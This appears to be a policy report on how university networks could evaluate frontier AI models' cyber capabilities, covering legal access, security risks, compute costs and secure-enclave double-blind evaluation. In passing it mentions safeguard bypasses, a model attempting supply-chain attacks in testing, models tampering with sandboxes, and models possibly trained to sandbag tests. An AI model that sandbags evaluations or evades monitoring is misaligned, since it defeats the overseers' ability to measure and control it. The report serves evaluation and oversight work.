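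The Commission may also appoint experts to carry out the evaluation, provided they have the right expertise and are independent of AI developers. Many university researchers could meet these conditions. Article 92 could therefore give a network access to a closed model without the developer's goodwill, if the Commission chooses to use this power.

The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and it does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation since. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks to get access, but it did not get Mythos 5.1.

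The Commission might not have been able to demand access to Mythos 5.1, because the Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market and only US organisations could use this one. An American export order could also forbid access that the Commission demanded, leaving the developer unable to obey both.

The EU's voluntary code, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, commits developers to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues note that "sufficient access" has no agreed interpretation. The developer also chooses the evaluator, and may go without one if a proper search finds nobody qualified. A recognised consortium of universities would make that exemption harder to claim.

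A dangerous-capability test looks like misuse, so a developer may close the accounts of researchers who test a released model without an agreement, or sue them. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, recommend a legal safe harbour to protect researchers from both. Signatories of the EU code already promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and follow the signatories' disclosure rules. That promise doesn't bind a prosecutor, or a company whose systems an AI agent attacks during a test.

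Beers and Toner also want the law to support research that a developer would rather decline. They cite a proposed US law under which the National Science Foundation, a public research funder, would vet projects and social media companies would have to supply the data. A similar law for AI would shift the decision about which universities are fit to test a model from the developer to a public body.

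### From one site to twenty

Developers also have real security reasons for keeping the number of evaluators small. Hurel and colleagues, with funding from Google, set these out in a matrix they developed with 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers. The matrix covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government bodies, so it applies more directly to universities than to AISI.

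The study rates types of access against seven security risks, which could lead to someone using a model to cause harm. Its summary gives six types of access, but the full matrix divides them more finely, into eight rows. The table below lists every high rating in the matrix.

| What the evaluator can reach | Rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Bypassing the safeguards |
| The model's internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
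| The model's internals, to change | Tampering with the model; bypassing the safeguards; access that outlasts the project; harmful use |
| Settings, such as the developer's standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Rebuilding a similar model; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and outside systems | Access that outlasts the project |
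| The computers that run the model | Stolen login details; access that outlasts the project |

These ratings are judgements based on workshops, published research and reported incidents, and the study calls them indicative. Google's funding is a reason for some caution, because developers benefit if outsiders think access is dangerous. But the study rates access to a model's answers, which is enough for most cyber-range tests, among the least risky types of access overall, and it doesn't argue for keeping evaluators out.

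The matrix does not account for the number of evaluators. Suppose each site has a 1% chance each year of losing its login details to an attacker, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of twenty sites does so in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. At 5% per site, the chance is about 64%. In practice the weakest sites would account for much of the risk, and a flaw in shared software could expose every site at once.

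The damage depends on what the attacker gets. An attacker who steals login details for a model with its safeguards off has a powerful hacking tool until somebody notices and cancels the account, but nobody can revoke a stolen copy of the weights. A developer might therefore reasonably let twenty universities send requests to a model on its own servers but refuse to give any of them the weights.

Part of the risk comes from the number of people involved, wherever they work. Forty researchers have as many passwords to lose in one institute as they do spread across twenty universities, but in one institute a single security team can watch them all. A network could get some of the same protection by giving each user a hardware security key and sending every request through a single gateway run by its coordinating office. The developer could then also check all the requests together for signs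 that somebody was trying to copy the model, which are harder to see across twenty separate accounts.

### When access depends on nationality

None of these precautions would have satisfied the June order, which based access on nationality. A university in the United States would have had to separate its American researchers from their foreign colleagues, which Anthropic could not do for its own users. Research groups in computer science are often international, so the order might have excluded the person who built a group's test.

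The 26 June exemption was more practical because it covered trusted partners and their foreign employees. It could still leave gaps in coverage at universities, where visiting researchers and many doctoral students are not employees.

An international network would be worse off. Almost all of its staff outside the United States would be foreign persons, and its members there would need licences to do anything with the model. If only the American members kept access, the others could not repeat their tests.

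A central institute outside the United States has no special exemption, and the wording of the June order covered both AISI's staff and a lecturer in Nairobi. But AISI had government backing and an existing relationship with Anthropic, and by late July it was testing Mythos 5. ENISA needed months of talks to get the same model. Universities in middle-income countries would probably need their governments to negotiate for them, and those governments have less influence in Washington than Britain or the EU.

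Informal controls could have the same effect as a formal order. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A university might then be refused access without learning whether the developer or the government decided.

### How a network could still get access

A network can best address the security problem by giving its members different levels of access. Developers already do this with customers. R&D World reports that since April 2026 they have restricted some of their most powerful models to vetted users, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind. Two or three vetted sites could run the tests that need an unprotected model, while the other members build those tests, try them on released models and check the results. The developer would then have to inspect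 two or three security teams instead of twenty. At least two sites should have full access so that they can check each other's results.

A coordinating office could also sign one contract for everyone. It would vet the members, hold the accounts and remove people who left. The exemption for trusted partners suggests that the US government will sometimes approve an organisation along with its foreign staff, and the office could apply for approval of all the members at once. The universities would still be separate legal bodies, so each would have to accept the terms and somebody would have to take on the liability. With only one contract, a single refusal, like the refusal to share Mythos 5.1, would shut out the whole network.

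Testing after release needs much less permission. Any university could have bought access to Fable 5 once it returned in July. Findings made then can still be useful, because a developer can change the safeguards on a model it runs itself. Within about two weeks of the June order, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also launched a programme for outside researchers to report new ways of getting past Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

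Public access is much less useful for measuring what the underlying model can do. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The user is notified, but an automated test that didn't check for the notification would record the weaker model's answers as Fable 5's. Mythos models have no general release, so a university outside the vetted programmes could wait indefinitely for access. For research that needs a model without such filters, it would have to use open-weight models, which are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

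Secure enclaves could ease developers' fears of theft, but they would not have solved the legal problem in June, because the Commerce Department treated using a model as an export even though the weights stayed on American servers.

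## The Kimi K3 assessment: how much computing an evaluation takes

Open-weight models avoid most of these access problems, because no government or company can switch off a copy that a university has already downloaded. But the university has to find its own computing, and the largest open models need a lot of it. One of them is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026. AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability within a week and published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

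### Results and caveats

The institutes used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Each task gives the model a vulnerability and gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The second test was "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step range, where each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

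The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks a month earlier, and with the best closed US models. The closed models' average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |
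| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the top two |

K3's average on the range is close to the 16 steps that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed with the same token limit. That puts K3 about five months behind on this test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. K3's one complete attack shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has a foothold. Its success rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts gives a standard 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 45%.

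The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so K3 was not compared with the versions the public uses. They did not need to do this for K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' scores are based on more tests.

The benchmark dated quickly. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the public version by September. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with recent vulnerabilities.

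### Whose computers ran the model

Moonshot offered K3 through its API from the first day and promised the weights by 27 July, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported at the time. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 26 July, three days after the assessment appeared. UK AISI and CAISI must therefore have used somebody else's service or received the weights early. They don't say which, only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led them to run a selective set of tests.

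K3 most likely ran on Moonshot's own machines during the July assessment. AISI avoided the developers' own services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it said it would test K3 on the same basis once the weights were out, so the July arrangement was presumably different. Sending a private test to a developer's server lets the developer see it. This may be why the institutes relied on a public benchmark and a range they had already used on many models, though neither has said so.

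If the institutes used the API, neither needed a large cluster for the assessment. A university with a paid account could have run ExploitBench on K3 that week without special permission. For scale, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that running K3 through the whole Intelligence Index, a set of general tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, cost $2,437.

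### Running Kimi K3 on rented machines

An evaluator might still want its own copy of K3 to keep a test private, to be sure the model doesn't change between runs, or to retrain it. The main constraint is memory, because the GPUs running K3 have to hold all 2.8 trillion of its parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits, they take up 2.8 terabytes and require at least 35 of the same GPUs.

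The files that Moonshot released are slightly larger than the 4-bit figure, at about 1.56 terabytes according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, so holding them takes 20 GPUs. Part of the difference comes from the format, MXFP4, which adds an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 parameters, or about 0.09 terabytes in total. Most of the rest comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left uncompressed. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* shows that only the "routed experts" use 4 bits. Nearly every layer has 896 of these interchangeable blocks, and the model selects 16 per layer for each token.

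Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's description of the model, *Kimi K3*. Using only these parameters greatly reduces the calculation but does not reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts.

Twenty GPUs would leave almost no room for the text that the model is working on. GPU servers usually hold eight GPUs each, so a more realistic minimum is three servers, with 24 GPUs and 0.36 terabytes of memory to spare. Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, says K3 runs more efficiently when more chips share fast connections. That matters to a company with thousands of customers, but an evaluator running a few attempts at a time could accept a slower model. It would probably have to, because Thunder Compute, another rental company, says the compressed weights need converting as the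 model runs on older chips such as Nvidia's H100.

Thunder Compute advertises older GPUs from $1.09 an hour, apparently for a single chip. Clusters with fast connections usually cost more, so the table also shows an assumed price of $3 an hour.

| | 24 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 1.92 TB | 5.12 TB |
| One week at $1.09 per GPU-hour | about $4,400 | about $11,700 |
| One week at $3 per GPU-hour | about $12,100 | about $32,300 |

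Paying by the token is cheaper for a single evaluation. K3's API costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An agent rereads much of its history at every step, so most of the tokens are input. If 95 million of the 100 million tokens in a range attempt are input, the attempt costs $360 and ten attempts cost $3,600, before any discount for repeated text.

Moonshot's licence lets other companies run K3 on their own infrastructure, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains. An evaluator can also buy tokens from one of these companies, which hides the test from Moonshot but not from the host.

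### How the token budget changes the result

For closed models, the evaluator's main computing cost is tokens. In its July 2026 briefing, AISI plotted each model's success rate against the tokens it had used. It found that the best models could do tasks about seven times as long when their budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. An evaluator with a small budget would miss some successes. About 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks were solved only after 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million.

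Small token budgets understate what newer models can do the most, because those models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A poorly funded evaluator would therefore also underestimate how fast models are improving.

The pattern has exceptions, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. AISI has checked the link between a task's length and the tokens it needs only in cyber and software tasks, so the link may not hold for biology.

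Universities can divide repeated attempts among themselves, since each attempt starts afresh, but they can't split one long attempt into short ones. Ten sites with 10 million tokens each could not have found what a single attempt with 100 million found, because each agent would have stopped before reaching the later steps. A consortium would do better to pool its money and agree on one budget, which would also make its members' scores comparable.

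AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. It is also looking for ways to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Either would help a small evaluator more than a large one.

### Stopping early

AISI has already released optstop, a free addition to its Inspect software that saves tokens in another way. Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to repeat each task, and then keep repeating tasks after the result is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool tracks the range in which the model's true performance probably lies. It stops the repeats when that range is narrow enough or when more runs no longer change it. Otherwise it completes the planned number.

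The main risk of stopping early is missing rare successes, because one success in 200 attempts may be what the evaluator is looking for. Optstop therefore requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It also records the reason for each decision so that a second laboratory can check it.

In AISI's trials, optstop cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The trials used public benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. These take little computing and are easy to repeat many times. A cyber range with ten planned attempts leaves much less room for savings, because even all ten give a wide margin of error. Optstop also reduces only the number of attempts, so it doesn't justify shortening each one.

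### What an attempt costs, and what a test costs to build

Published costs for a single attempt are low. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated company attack at about £65. The range was almost certainly "The Last Ones", and £65 is close to AISI's figure of $85 for an Opus 4.6 attempt. The higher costs in the table are for AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, and come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

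| Range and model | Cost of an attempt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 | about $46 | 100 million tokens, at the developer's prices |
| The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 100 million tokens, at the developer's prices |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | Median successful attempt |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | $429 | Median successful attempt |

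These prices don't show that attacks have become more expensive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy is much better defended than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had their cyber safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them more starting access than AISI intended.

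At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000 and GPT-6 Astra's 11 about $4,700. Many university departments could afford that. But token prices vary. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which implies about $425 for an attempt at "The Last Ones".

Costs also add up when an evaluator tests many models in many ways. One university leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

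Time may be a greater problem than money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, so 12 runs of that length in a row would take nearly eight days. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, so it must have run several attempts at once. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. After the July incident, a run of that length needs someone available overnight to stop it. At an assumed £30 an hour, paying someone to cover the whole run would cost almost £1,300, about four times as much as the tokens, although one person could watch several runs.

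Building the test costs far more than running it. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI has not published the cost. If five people had worked on it full time, at £100,000 a year each, their time alone would have cost more than £200,000, compared with roughly £5,000 for both models' successful runs. The first models to solve the range did so the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

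Evaluators therefore have to keep paying for new ranges, and most of that money goes to skilled people. Universities could share this work by having each group build one range for everyone to use. But every extra site that holds a copy makes a leak more likely.

### Work that still needs a large cluster

Retraining a large open model takes far more memory than running it. The usual method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter: the parameter itself, a more precise copy, the latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. For K3, that comes to about 45 terabytes, which would fill 560 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the training text. At $3 per GPU-hour, those GPUs would cost about $40,000 a day.

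A less demanding method freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. It needs little more memory than running the model, so K3 might fit on Moonshot's recommended 64 GPUs. Someone trying to misuse the model would probably choose this method too, which makes it a reasonable first test.

Such tests have become more important since October 2026, when Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered attacks. Anyone with the weights can try to restore the ability, and an evaluator has to try it too to find out how hard it is. The same month, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further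 training could sometimes undo it.

Studying a model's internals also requires running it on machines that the researcher controls, or on a service built for the purpose. Storage is a problem too. K3 has 93 layers, and each passes on 7,168 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a full record takes 1.3 megabytes per token, so a record of a million-token transcript would take up almost as much space as the model itself. Researchers therefore have to choose a few layers or a few moments to record.

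University groups often run compressed copies of large models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 to fit the available GPU memory. By the arithmetic used for K3, either model would fit at that size on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Findings from a compressed copy may need checking on the original. K3 can be compressed less because Moonshot already releases it mostly in 4-bit form.

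Shared academic machines are large enough for most of this work. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so running K3 on 64 of them would use about 1% of the machine, and retraining it in full would use about a tenth. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on public supercomputers and on systems that companies contribute. India's government also has a pool of GPUs.

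The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University leads, is closer to what research on model internals needs. It keeps open models loaded on shared machines, so researchers elsewhere can record or change a model's internal activity without hosting it. Its pilot included a version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion parameters, which take up about 0.8 terabytes at 16 bits each. K3 would need about twice that much memory.

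Getting time on these machines quickly is harder. Researchers usually apply for an allocation and wait in a queue, which works for a long study but not for a test that has to finish within days of a model's release. NAIRR serves researchers based in the United States, so an international network would need a second source of computing time. A consortium could ask for a standing reservation of a few dozen GPUs, with the right to more at short notice, much as AISI has priority on Britain's machines.

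The facility would also need stronger security than open weights seem to require, because a copy of K3 that evaluators had retrained to be better at hacking could be more dangerous than any model the public can download.

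## The Gemini enclave pilot: testing without exposing the model or the test

Anyone who rents enough GPUs can test Kimi K3 in private, because Moonshot published the weights. With a closed model, normally either the developer has to hand over the weights, which may be stolen, or the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where they may end up in the next model's training data. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to avoid both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how two outside evaluators tested a Gemini model inside a secure enclave, whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

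### What each side wants to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a mutual privacy problem in which evaluators and developers each need information that the other wants to keep private. Evaluators can use details of a model's internals, training data and safeguards to interpret their results, but developers treat these details as trade secrets. Developers want to know that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits, but watching them would reveal the test.

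Evaluators have several reasons to keep a test secret. Leaked questions can inflate a model's score, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows the method can also prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the case of Volkswagen's cars, which detected the official emissions test from inputs such as steering wheel position and changed how the engine ran.

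Some developers promise not to keep certain API customers' data, but those customers cannot check whether the promise is kept. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on its "semi-private" questions and held back the fully private ones.

Keeping a test secret from the developer can also make it worse. After one early outside evaluation, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues think independence may be worth that loss, and that developers could make up for much of it by giving evaluators deeper access.

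### How an enclave keeps both secrets

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report, set out the procedure, which has roughly seven steps:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
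2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The cloud company can switch the machine off but cannot read the memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. This is called measurement.
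4. The chip signs a report of the fingerprints, which is the attestation. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it expects. It also supplies a random number for the report to include, which stops anyone from reusing an old one.
5. Both sides need to know which software produces those fingerprints. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical copy, anyone can rebuild it and compare. Programmers call this a reproducible build.
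6. Each side uploads its code and its secret material, and reviews the other's code. Either can black out sensitive passages, provided a tool confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both sides approve.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

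Much depends on the software review in steps 5 and 6. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's enclaves, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports 28 problems in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded settings after taking the fingerprint, so an insider at Meta could have added malicious code without changing the fingerprint.

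### The 2026 pilot and the 2024 trial

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, also a non-profit, makes PySyft, the software the two sides used to submit and approve code.

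AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's institute used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

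Trask and colleagues give neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so the pilot is evidence only about the procedure, not about Gemini. It also focused more on whether the model would give harmful answers than on how much it could help an attacker.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an earlier, simpler version that OpenMined tried in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. Neither side used anything secret.

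| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | AISI | AVERI, then Singapore's institute |
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Model | GPT-2, which is public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is closed |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Private prompts |
| Machine | Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud | One Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
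| Could the evaluator see the model's design? | Yes | Not in full |

The pilot's main achievement is moving from public to secret material. Google's security, legal and engineering staff had to agree that the company's weights were safe, and MLCommons had to risk leaking prompts that would then lose much of their value.

In 2024, agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transfer and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. That share was unusually small because the test used only five rows of data, whereas a cyber-range attempt can run for many hours. But the 28 minutes excluded the time each organisation spent getting permission to take part. According to the 2026 report, legal agreements and code review were also the main bottleneck, ahead of computing, though it gives no durations for them.

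A review of a different system gives some idea of the effort. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute, an enclave service that Google built for its own users. That included 15 person-days to write and review a public summary. A university consortium couldn't pay for that before every test, so it would need software that could be reviewed once and then reused.

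### What the evaluators had to take on trust

The pilot did not follow all seven steps in full. To do so, Google's engineers would have had to rewrite Gemini to run only on open-source components, which they judged too large a job for the project, so some of the code could not be inspected or checked against the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

The enclave's operating system was another gap. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy without Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

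These gaps matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that reading an enclave's contents would take collusion between the cloud company and the chipmaker, but this is less reassuring when the cloud company's own model is being tested. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because it ran in Microsoft's cloud. Google employees also make up half of the 2026 report's 30 authors, and nobody outside the project appears to have published a review of it.

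The arrangement was still safer for AVERI than an API. Google would have had to deliberately defeat its own security to see the prompts, whereas an API would have given it them automatically. The arrangement also made accidental leaks into training data much less likely.

### Attacks on the hardware

Even a perfect software review would not rule out an attack on the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with physical access to a machine and less than $1,000 of equipment can break the protection of current Intel and AMD server processors. On fully updated Intel machines, the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can run unprotected software and present a valid report that it is protected. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work without any protection. Gemini ran on the same kind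 of hardware, an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU.

Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that a fix would require hardware changes and calls waiting for one unrealistic. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips.

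It therefore matters who houses the machine. A developer has good reason to refuse to send its weights to an enclave in a university department, where a visitor might tamper with the server. An evaluator has a similar reason to be wary of the developer's own data centre. A secure data centre run by a third party would suit both better. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign certificates for the individual chips they manage, so that a remote user can check whose machine is running the test. Any organisation could do this, including a university or a national supercomputing centre, but the user can rely on the certificate only if the organisation has good physical security and trustworthy staff.

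### Larger models and longer tests

Flash-Lite fitted on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but Kimi K3's files are about twenty times that size. Trask and colleagues say the next milestone for their system is clusters of many enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has already run GLM-5.1, a 744-billion-parameter model much larger than Flash-Lite, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. They write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used.

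Pour Demain also recorded the model's internal activity with vllm-lens, a free tool from AISI. The enclave made this 33–38% slower, compared with about 7% for ordinary use of the same model. The processor normally sends the GPU one instruction per token, which replays a stored sequence. Recording internal activity requires hundreds of separate instructions, and each crosses an encrypted link. Recording slows a run more than the enclave does. In the timings for another model, it made a run take about 3.5 times as long even on an unprotected machine.

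Pour Demain showed that a small organisation can do this kind of white-box work in an enclave, but GLM-5.1 is open-weight, so no developer had to risk anything. The hardware is also improving. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that Nvidia's newer chips, which also encrypt the links between GPUs, can run protected models almost as fast as unprotected ones when the software is well configured.

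Long tests of agents are harder to fit into an enclave. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) found in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that much of the research covers single calls to a model, and only part of it carries over to agents. An enclave can protect the model and its memory, but not the tools and services outside it.

A cyber range shows the difficulty. If the range is outside the enclave, every command the agent issues leaves the protected area, and the developer has to be sure that nothing secret leaves with it. A link that carried only the model's text would limit the damage. At about two bytes per token, even 100 million tokens could carry at most about 0.2 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of a large model's weights. But agents also move files and open network connections. Putting the whole range inside the enclave would keep that traffic inside, but the developer would then have to approve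 an entire simulated network.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer, because the machine would halt if a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox. But they also give some reason to doubt this. They explain that the fingerprints describe the software as it loads, and warn that anyone who can log in afterwards may be able to change it. An enclave would therefore still need the live monitoring that AISI added after its July incident, and the monitor would have to run inside the enclave, as part of the software that both sides approve.

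### The NIST agreement and other proposals

The US government has also taken an interest in OpenMined's software, which the August pilot used. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement on 27 March. CAISI and OpenMined plan to run evaluations that keep the model, data or benchmark secret, and to use what they learn in voluntary standards. The announcement gives aims but no results. Its examples of what to measure are AI's effects on workers and productivity, so dangerous capabilities may not come first. The pilot's report doesn't list CAISI among the participants.

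Other proposals are further from use. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a standard interface that would let evaluators examine a model's internals without seeing the weights, with strict limits on what can leave the enclave. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for production, but the evaluation software still has to be built and tested.

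*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof cases with a second processor that checks how they are used. Rival states could then verify each other's test results without seeing the models. The second processor would run open-source software, and the case would erase the chip's secrets if anyone tried to open it. This would prevent the physical attacks possible on today's enclaves, if the cases could withstand attack by a determined state. It would not reveal whether a model had been trained to do badly on the test, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

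### What a university network could use

With an enclave, a university could test a closed model on a rented machine, without a cluster of its own or a secure place to store the weights. Either side can start the enclave and pay for it, and a single H100 costs a few dollars an hour. Some universities could also build the system themselves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype, built at the University of Cambridge, that ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small version of Meta's Llama. The prototype's enclave had no GPU, so 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Enclaves with GPUs have since removed most of that extra cost.

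The Cambridge design would help evaluators without an established reputation because it publishes a signed record tying each score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. A government that had never heard of the university could check that the test had run on that model, and users could later confirm that they were using the same model. The record doesn't cover how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the model's capabilities, so a low score would still need separate evidence of sufficient effort.

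A network could also share secret tests more safely. One member could run another's questions in an enclave without seeing them, so the network wouldn't have to keep a copy at every site. Several members could independently rebuild the enclave's software and compare fingerprints, and one honest report of a mismatch would be enough to expose a substitution. Few central institutes could arrange that many independent checks from their own staff.

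Developers can still decline to take part, and an enclave requires more work from them than an API does, because they have to prepare the model for an unfamiliar machine and review the evaluator's code. They could easily refuse twenty universities with twenty different set-ups. A consortium would do better to maintain one set of software and a matching contract, and have developers approve them once. Developers may build some of the technology for their own reasons, since Anthropic has published design principles for serving AI models from enclaves.

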